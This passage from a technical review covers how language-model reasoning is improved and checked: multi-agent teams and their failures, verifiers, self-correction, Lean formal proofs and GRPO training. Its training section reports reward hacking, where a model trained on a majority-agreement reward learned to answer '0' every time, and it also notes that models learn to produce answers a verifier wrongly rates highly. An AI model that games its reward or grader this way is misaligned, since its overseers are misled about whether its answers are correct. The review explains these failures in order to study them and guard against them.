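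The equation explains only about 37% of the variance in configurations held out from the fitting. A much simpler version, using just the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. The full equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations, but it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three newer models that Kim and colleagues tried.

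Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the threshold on customer service, with a language model playing the customer. Their team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the company's database and an adviser on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and domain and tied in one. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average. In two of the 13, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts that a team will do better, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

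However, the team had a serious design flaw. The coordinator never saw the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only 25% of the coordinator's orders for changes exactly as written. Some orders named tools that did not exist. When Yang and Shi gave the coordinator the definitions, the share rose to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the main experiment. Their results are therefore weak evidence against well-designed teams, though they do show that a team won't necessarily help when a single agent scores poorly.

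### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues classified failures in 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks for building agent teams. They defined 14 types of failure in three groups:

| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task instructions; repeating finished steps | About 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information; ignoring another agent's message | About 32% |
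| Verification | Stopping too early; checking badly or not at all | About 24% |

Many of these problems are fixable without a better model. Two redesigns of one software-writing framework raised its success rate by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points with the same underlying model.

The list of 14 failure types is a starting point for reviewing transcripts, but most systems need additions to it. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures into 65 types, and 63% of the failures it collected from the code-sharing site GitHub belong to types with no counterpart on the list. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise when agents have different owners and private information. How often each type occurs also depends on the system. In *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026), badly divided tasks caused 34%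 of the failures in one coding system and none in two other systems.

### Tracing a failure

A late, visible error often has an earlier cause. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also holds that if one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent lets it through, the decisive failure is the missed check.

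In one study, experts marked the responsible component and the decisive step in 220 failed runs from three systems. An AI agent that could search the full logs named the right component 65.9% of the time but the right step only 30.3% of the time. When the logs left out the instructions and messages each component had received, step accuracy fell to 19%. Letting the agent rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3%. Developers should therefore save every component's inputs as well as its outputs, and treat an automatic diagnosis as a list of places to look.

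*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) traces an error to the step where it occurred without generating any text. It took 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model and identified the step more accurately.

### Tolerating faulty agents

Some systems try to reach the right result even when an agent is faulty. Classical methods for computer networks work only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to exceed this limit in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* by giving more weight to more confident agents. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the system then returns the answer with the highest average confidence.

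One study tested groups of seven agents, six of them faulty. When a probe of the model's internal activity supplied the confidence scores, the system returned the correct answer every time. All seven agents ended with that answer when each was connected to every other, but only 43% did when they formed a chain. The agents' own stated confidence scores worked much less well. With those scores, the fully connected group was right only 30% of the time on questions about safe and unsafe requests.

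These results come from ten questions per dataset, chosen because strong models tend to get them right and weak models tend to get them wrong. The faulty agents gave wrong answers but did not try to fake high confidence. For most teams, checking the work itself is safer.

### Deciding whether to divide a task

Checks are easiest to build where a program can test the output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives this as a reason agents do well at software engineering. It contrasts software engineering with long-term planning, where there is no early sign of whether a plan is good and early errors affect every later step.

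A developer can decide in five steps:

1. **Measure one agent.** Run it several times on each of a sample of tasks, with the budget the team would have. If it succeeds on well over half of them, a team has to earn its place. The 45% figure is a rough guide, so a lower score justifies a trial and no more.
2. **List the subtasks and what each one needs from the others.** If each step depends on the one before, keep one agent. If its errors increase as the context fills, have it write a summary and start afresh every few steps.
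3. **Find a check for each intermediate result,** such as a test, a total that must match or a source that must contain the quoted figure. If good checks exist, use a coordinator that applies them before passing results on. If they don't, keep handoffs to a minimum and have a person review the results that later steps rely on most.
4. **Build the smallest team that fits the subtasks.** Kim and colleagues estimate that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four. Give the coordinator the tool definitions, and pass exact values and source passages along with any summary.
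5. **Compare the team with one agent and with a majority vote at the same cost.** Keep the team only if it completes more whole tasks, since success on the individual subtasks can hide losses at the handoffs.

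## Checking reasoning with verifiers, tools and proof checkers

Several of the methods described so far work best with a verifier, a program or model that can recognise a correct answer or step. With a good verifier, even a model that is right in only one run out of five can be useful.

### Four checks on one problem

Suppose a model has to add up all the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. It writes three steps:

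1. The multiples of 3 add up to 1,683.
2. The multiples of 5 add up to 1,050.
3. The total is 1,683 + 1,050 = 2,733.

The first two steps are right, but the third counts 15, 30 and the other multiples of 15 twice. These add up to 315, and subtracting that once gives the correct answer, 2,418.

The weakest check is to have the model reread its own work. It may notice the double counting, but whatever led it to make the mistake can also lead it to approve the result. A second model isn't already committed to the solution and may mark step 3 as false. It can still miss the error, because even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

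Running code is a stronger check. A short program that adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5 will print 2,418. The program must use a different method from the model's solution, because one that copied the model's three steps would repeat the error. A calculator would also miss the error, since it would confirm that 1,683 + 1,050 is 2,733.

The strongest check is a formal proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. The user writes the claim in a formal language such as Lean. If the problem is to add the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, Lean will accept a valid proof that the sum is 2,418, and nobody can write a valid proof that it is 2,733. But the user still has to state the claim correctly. In Lean's mathematics library, `range 100` means the numbers from 0 to 99, so a claim that uses it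 leaves out 100. Lean will then accept a valid proof that the sum is 2,318, which is correct for the numbers up to 99 but not for the original problem.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

In self-correction, a model answers, reviews its answer and then answers again. Early papers reported large gains from this. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of those gains depended on the answer key. The software had used the key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Without the key, accuracy fell.

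| Model | Questions | First answer | After two reviews | Up to two reviews, stopping with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common sense test fell sharply because the model switched to other options. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer seems to have pushed it toward one of them. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 both lost accuracy with all three wordings of the request tried.

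Other reported gains from self-correction came from better instructions. In one writing task, self-correction had raised a model's score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the review prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved that explanation into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in a single call, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Newer models do better, especially when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of task. In one, the model had to assign true or false to each variable to make a long logical formula true. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. The table gives some of the results as shares of the full set of questions.

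| Task | Model | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Logical formulas | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

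On the formulas, self-correction removed about two thirds of the models' errors on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a fifth of its answers for a net gain of 1.2 points. Stav and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain less because they have little left to correct or already revise their work while reasoning. They did not compare self-correction with a majority vote or more thinking using the same amount of computation, so the gains may partly reflect the extra computation.

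*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, including reasoning models, accuracy fell when self-correction continued past a certain point. A very high revision rate is also a warning sign. In a word game where the model gives clues to a partner, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and ended up with a lower score.

### Correction with outside feedback

Models are often better at fixing errors than at finding them. *AhaPro* (2026), a test of how models change course while solving picture puzzles, cites earlier work in which models made better corrections when they were told where their mistakes were. Tools can supply that information. A failed test shows which input produced the wrong result, and an error message may identify the line of code where the error occurred.

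Das, Jha and colleagues, in *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*, used a language model to repair bugs in chip designs. The language model writes a repair based on a failed assertion, which is a condition that the design should always meet but did not. A model checker, a program that proves whether a design meets stated conditions, then accepts or rejects the repair. The system repaired up to 98% of single-line bugs and 93% of multi-line bugs. The researchers inserted these bugs into one processor design, so bugs that arise in ordinary work may be harder to fix.

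A similar loop can check factual reasoning. Anand and colleagues describe a system in which the model proposes a chain of facts, checks each link against a database of known relations, and revises the chain if a link is missing from the database. This works only for facts in the database.

### Verifiers that score answers or steps

When no program can test the answer, developers can train a model to judge it. An outcome verifier gives one score to a whole solution. To train one, developers have a model solve many problems with known answers, label each solution by whether its final answer is right, and train the verifier to predict the label. These labels are easy to produce, but a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step is still labeled correct. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, about one in six correct answers contained such a step.

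A step verifier scores each step of a solution separately. People can label the steps, or a program can label them by having the model continue the solution several times from each step and recording how often it reaches the known answer. The second method costs less but can mark a false step as correct if the model later recovers from it.

The verifier then combines the step scores, often by multiplying them. If it gives the three steps of the sum above probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.15 of being correct, the solution scores 0.14, and the low third score identifies the step to check. However, multiplication penalises long solutions. A solution with thirty steps at 0.98 each scores only 0.55, even if every step is right.

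The best-known comparison is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. The researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and let each method choose one. The step verifier was right on 78.2% of the problems, the outcome verifier on 72.4% and a majority vote on 69.6%. The two verifiers were trained on different sets of solutions, but scoring steps also did better in a smaller experiment with matched training data.

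A general-purpose model can also act as a judge without special training. This is quick to set up, but such judges can miss a lot, as one did in Ren and colleagues' study of shortcuts.

There are three common ways to use the scores:

- **Best of n:** the system generates n solutions and returns the one with the highest score.
- **Weighted vote:** the system adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total.
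- **Search:** the verifier scores partial solutions, and the system continues only the promising ones.

Search can save computation by dropping weak partial solutions early, but a wrong score then does more damage because the system never finishes the path it dropped. *AhaPro* cites work on mathematical reasoning in which wrongly ranked candidates and wrongly dropped paths limited the benefit of more search.

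### How far to trust an accepted answer

The share of accepted answers that are right depends on how often the solver is right as well as on the verifier's accuracy. Suppose a verifier judges 2,000 answers, accepting 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

| Solver's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
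| 30% | 570 of 600 | 140 of 1,400 | 80% |
| 5% | 95 of 100 | 190 of 1,900 | 33% |

In general, if the solver is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

A verifier that works well on ordinary questions can still accept mostly wrong answers on the hardest ones, where people most want its help. On hard questions, rejecting more wrong answers helps far more than accepting more right ones. If a solver is right 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, only 33% of the accepted answers are right. Accepting every right answer would raise that share to only 34%, while accepting 1% of wrong answers instead of 10% would raise it to 83%.

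A second verifier with the same error rates would have nearly as large an effect if the two made mistakes independently. Requiring both to accept would reduce b to 1% and a to about 90%, and 83% of accepted answers would be right. Running the same judge twice would not achieve this, because both runs would tend to accept the same wrong answers.

If attempts are independent, retrying until the verifier accepts an answer does not make that answer more likely to be right. In the 5% case, it is still right only a third of the time. On a question that the solver can never get right, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers has a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, chance of accepting at least one in 50 attempts. A system that must sometimes abstain therefore needs a limit on retries.

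### Why heavy selection finds the verifier's mistakes

The more solutions a system generates, the more likely it is that the verifier will rate a wrong one very highly, which is a further problem with choosing the highest-scoring solution.

Suppose 30% of a model's solutions to a question are right, and a verifier gives each of these a score of 0.9. Nearly all the wrong solutions score 0.2, but one in 1,000 of all solutions is wrong and scores 0.99. If the system samples n solutions and returns the one with the highest score, its answer is right when the sample contains at least one right solution and no wrong solution that scores 0.99. The probability of this is 0.999ⁿ − 0.699ⁿ.

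| Solutions generated | Chance that the chosen one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

The verifier misjudges only one solution in 1,000, but when it is used to select a solution from a large batch, the selected solution is usually one it misjudged.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI found that accuracy on school mathematics rose with the number of solutions up to about 400, then began to fall. Lightman and colleagues' step verifier kept its lead with far more solutions, so the point where accuracy starts to fall depends on the verifier.

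A weighted vote is less vulnerable to solutions the verifier overrates. In the example with 1,000 solutions, the 300 or so right ones would have a total score of about 270. The wrong ones would total about 141 even if they all gave the same answer, so a single misleading solution could not win. The vote offers less protection when right answers are rare. Training a model on a verifier's scores repeatedly favors high-scoring solutions, so the model can learn to produce whatever the verifier overrates.

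### What a Lean proof guarantees

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof includes every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer checks each step, so it makes no difference whether a person or an unreliable model wrote the proof. A model can fail many times, because the user needs only one attempt that passes.

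Until recently, formal proofs were rare because they took so much work to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean.

A proof checker verifies the formal statement, which may differ from the one in the paper. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof and the mistake can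 go unnoticed.

An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the original, but some statements rest on many new definitions. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. Stating the theorem formally takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. An error in them would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

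The user also has to check that the proof is complete. Lean has a placeholder called `sorry` that closes any goal without proving it. Abramov (2025) demonstrates this in *The Math Is Haunted* by using `sorry` to "prove" that 2 = 2. Lean prints a warning when a file contains `sorry`, and a built-in command lists every assumption behind a theorem, including `sorry`. Compiling the whole project is just as necessary and can require powerful hardware. Xena's author ran out of memory on the Fermat proof and finished compiling it on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

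Lean's own code can contain errors too. Xena mentions one past bug that affected Lean's soundness, meaning its ability to rule out proofs of false statements. Running a proof through a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

### The OpenAI manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. About 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to Xena.

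A complete Lean proof of the main theorem would have exposed the error, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step. But the three withdrawals are weak evidence for the value of formal proof, because they all came from one mistake, and a mistake placed at random had a 55% chance of being in the manuscripts without Lean code. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls normal for research at this level.

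A paper's Lean code also may not cover its main result. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release, OpenAI had also warned that some results without formal proofs might have problems.

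According to Xena, the remaining Lean proofs will probably pass every check, but as of November nobody had gone through them all systematically. A reader who wants to rely on one of these results first needs to find the theorem in the Lean file and compare it with the one in the paper.

### Proofs about software

The same method can prove facts about programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, an earlier project of this kind, took 20 person-years.

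*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a project that started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. A proof covers every possible input, including those a fuzz test never tries. Claude's proofs came to 180 million lines. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof.

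EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the compiled versions of 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not show that a library does its job correctly, so an image decoder could produce the wrong picture every time without crashing.

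A proof is harder to interpret when the model that wrote it also wrote the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated a software toolkit into Lean and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run does not show the code is correct, because the specification may leave out what matters. They work for a company that sells verification, but their objection follows from the fact that a proof shows only that code meets its specification. Someone who knows what the software is for should therefore read the specification, even if nobody reads the proof.

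### Choosing and testing a check

The strongest check that fits the task is usually the right one. Code and unit tests take little compute to run and suit calculations, data work and programming. A formal proof makes sense when an error would have serious consequences and someone can state precisely what has to be true. A trained verifier or an AI judge is the fallback for work that no program can test. Self-correction is worth trying mainly when the model can check its answer against explicit conditions.

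Before relying on a verifier, a developer should use expert-graded answers to measure how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Showing that it rarely accepts wrong answers takes many examples. If it accepts none of 300 wrong answers, the true rate is probably below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

When a system selects answers from large batches, the developer should run the whole system at its intended batch size and have experts grade the answers it returns. Testing the verifier on a random sample of wrong answers is not enough, because the system tends to select the wrong answers that the verifier scores highest. The developer should repeat the test with smaller batches and compare the results with a majority vote over the same solutions, which needs no verifier.

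| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews spoil about as many answers as they repair | The model can't tell which of its answers are wrong | Outside feedback, or no review |
| Accuracy falls as the batch grows | Selection is finding the verifier's mistakes | Smaller batches, or a weighted vote |
| Verifier scores rise but expert grades do not | The solutions appeal to the verifier without being better | New training examples from the solutions that fooled it |
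| Code passes its tests but fails in use | The tests miss important cases, or share the solution's mistake | Tests written by someone who has not seen the solution |
| A formal proof is much easier than expected | The formal statement may be weaker than the intended one | An expert comparison of the two statements |

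## Training a model to reason correctly

Verifiers check an answer after the model has written it. Developers can also use them during training so that the model itself gets more answers right.

### Two routes

In supervised training, the model reads a question with a worked solution, and training raises the probability it gives to each token of the solution. The solutions can come from people, from a stronger model (distillation), or from the model itself, if a program keeps only the attempts that reached the right answer (rejection fine-tuning). *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 150 studies and describes such data as often the key to whether training succeeds.

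Worked solutions can show a model steps that it would never write on its own. But the model learns to copy everything in them, including unnecessary or false steps. Distillation also depends on the quality of the teacher model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that distillation can make a model forget earlier skills if developers don't control the mix of training data.

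Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only questions and an automatic way to check the answers. The model writes its own solutions, a program gives each one a reward (usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong), and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. As *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) points out, this limits the method to tasks with a checker, such as mathematics and competitive programming. Developers often use supervised training first, then reinforcement learning.

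### Group relative policy optimisation

The usual algorithm for the second route is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO saves that cost by comparing answers to the same question with one another:

1. Sample a group of answers to one question. DeepSeekMath used 64.
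2. Score each answer.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. Update the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. One caps the effect of each update, and the other penalises the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself.

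If the model answers a question four times and gets it right once, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The rarer result always has the stronger effect, so with three right answers out of four, each right one would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73.

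Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If the one right answer contains a false step, the update makes that step more likely too.

### Choosing questions of the right difficulty

If all four answers are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all four are right. A question is useful only when its group contains both results. If the model is right with probability p and the group has n answers, the chance of a mixed group is

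1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of a right answer | Mixed groups, 8 answers | Mixed groups, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Developers select questions that the model sometimes, but not always, gets right, and repeat the selection as it improves. Sampling more answers per question makes some of the hard questions usable but takes more compute.

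Dividing by the standard deviation also affects which questions count most. If only one of 64 answers is right, its advantage is 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward questions whose results hardly vary. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division, but that weakens the signal from rare successes on hard questions, which may be the most valuable ones.

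### New ability or more dependable ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new kinds of problems or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes a model more likely to give right answers it could already produce. They compared models before and after training using pass@k, the share of questions a model gets right at least once in k runs. A question that the base model (the model before this training) gets right 2% of the time looks almost impossible in a single run, but the model has a 99.4% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 runs. The trained model should therefore lead at small k but lose its lead at large k if training only raises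 that 2%, whereas the lead should last if training adds ability.

On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models did better than their base models with a single attempt per question, but the base models overtook them when both had more attempts, typically tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. However, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested.

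*DeepSeekMath* had already reported a milder version of this result, in which reinforcement learning improved majority votes but not pass@k.

#### Were the base models guessing?

Given hundreds of tries, a model can reach the correct answer by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a run as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems with up to 1,024 runs per problem. The difference was much less clear on two easier problem sets.

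Wen and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning, running it several times per solution and checking some of the hardest problems by hand. Yue and colleagues had earlier relied on human readers, who checked the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of those problems, and for five out of six AIME problems. Guessing explains part of the result on AIME, but it can't explain why the base models also overtook the trained ones on programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

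#### Evidence from agents

Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, extended the comparison to agents that use tools, with 14 pairs of base and finished models on three benchmarks. The base models' advantage from repeated runs was larger than the finished models' in 36 of the 42 combinations at 128 runs. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on WebShop, a test of online shopping tasks, the results were:

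| Tasks solved in | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 runs | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Some runs | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| No runs | 12.4% | 44.0% |

After training, the model reliably solved a quarter of the tasks but could no longer solve many others that it had occasionally solved before. The base model overtook the trained one when each had about three runs per task. For the smallest Gemma model, the base version had still not overtaken the trained one at 128 runs.

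This comparison covers everything developers did after the first stage of training, not just reinforcement learning. The base models also had a special prompt and more lenient rules for calling tools, and they did far worse on two of the benchmarks without them. The finished models ran with thinking turned off, so the study provides little evidence about how much ability reasoning models gain from writing long chains of thought.

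A separate experiment isolated the effect of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. GRPO raised pass@1 from 20.7% to 36.5% but lowered pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.3%. Oh and colleagues then raised the sampling temperature during training on puzzles where the model kept failing and lowered it on those where it usually succeeded. This brought pass@1 to 39.1% and pass@128 to 72.5%, which shows that much of the drop in pass@128 was avoidable.

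*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the curves cross in the same way for Qwen3-14B and calls the answer decisive. But the test had only 30 problems, and the gain on a single run was 2.1 points, equivalent to less than one problem.

#### Evidence for new ability

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew all of the model's training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded this limit.

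Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 runs per problem. Afterward, it solved problems in both groups within 16 runs. It had learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" into "a" in one step instead of going through "bc". It had never seen such combined steps in training, and the reward did not require them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. At four increasing levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 runs. Before training, the model rarely solved any of these within 1,024 runs. Every solution used at least one valid combined step. When they tested the trained model on a combined step that its training had never required, it applied the step correctly on seven of nine circuits.

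The new ability was to combine steps the model already knew into a shorter route. It did not reliably appear later when the first stage of training included the rules but seldom applied several in a row. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the base model should already have the basic skills that later training builds on.

Cai and colleagues tried to train models to solve questions that the base model could not. They drew up to 256 answers per question to measure its difficulty for the model, wrote worked solutions for about 20 questions near or just beyond the model's limit, trained on those, and then ran GRPO. They ran this cycle three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Since the method includes a teacher, this result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation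 adds ability. However, two of the three test sets were AIME problems, which a model may answer correctly by luck in 256 tries.

The studies suggest that the standard training method mostly makes models more reliable at what they can already do. Models have gained new abilities when they already had the component skills and sometimes succeeded in using them, or when a teacher supplied what was missing. *Select and Improve* (2026) proposes that reliability may improve because training teaches a model which of its existing strategies suits each problem.

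The goal of improving reliability is often to make a single answer more likely to be correct. Training for this directly helps a service that answers each question once, but it may hurt a system that can generate many answers and check them, because training can remove the rare correct answers that a verifier would have found.

### What rewarding the final answer misses

#### Right answers by wrong steps

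Rewarding correct final answers can still favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning succeeds more often. Wen and colleagues prove this for GRPO with large groups. If half of a model's solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%, the average advantage is 0.61 for sound solutions and −0.61 for unsound ones. Questions with easily guessed answers make poor training material because unsound solutions often get them right too. If unsound solutions were also right 90% of the time, both averages would be zero, and training would not favour sound reasoning.

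Even when training improves a model's reasoning, it does so slowly. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model got most of the easier training questions right nearly every time after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

GRPO has an advantage over rejection fine-tuning here because it also learns from failed solutions. In the string experiment, rejection fine-tuning learned faster at first and then stalled. It trained the model to repeat invalid steps whenever they appeared in a successful solution, while GRPO made those steps less likely if they were more common in failed solutions.

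Training can also raise accuracy without making the chain of thought important to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of task and measured its chains in two ways. The first is how much the probability of the final answer changes when the chain is cut off at each token. The second is whether another model, given the chain with the answer removed, reaches the same conclusion with and without seeing the question. The first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where the finished chains scored low on both measures, training the model to answer without a chain worked about as well.

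#### Narrow transfer

In Wen and colleagues' study, the trained model did well on AIME but showed no improvement on Minerva. It was trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems with free-form answers. Gains can transfer better within a subject. DeepSeekMath's reinforcement learning used only two English-language sets of mathematics problems, and scores rose on every mathematics benchmark tested, including the Chinese ones.

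#### Answers fitted to the grader

Training tends to favor answers that the grader wrongly scores highly, just as selecting from large batches does. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model trained without an answer key, using a reward for answers that matched the majority of the group. The model learned to give "0" as its final answer, so all the answers agreed and earned the highest possible reward even though they were wrong.

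### Rewarding more than the final answer

One remedy is to score each step. *DeepSeekMath* used a model to grade steps and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that followed. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this beat scoring whole answers on both benchmarks tested. However, accurate step labels are hard to get. *DeepSeekMath* puts the error rate at about 20% in PRM800K, the set of roughly 800,000 human labels used to train OpenAI's step verifier.

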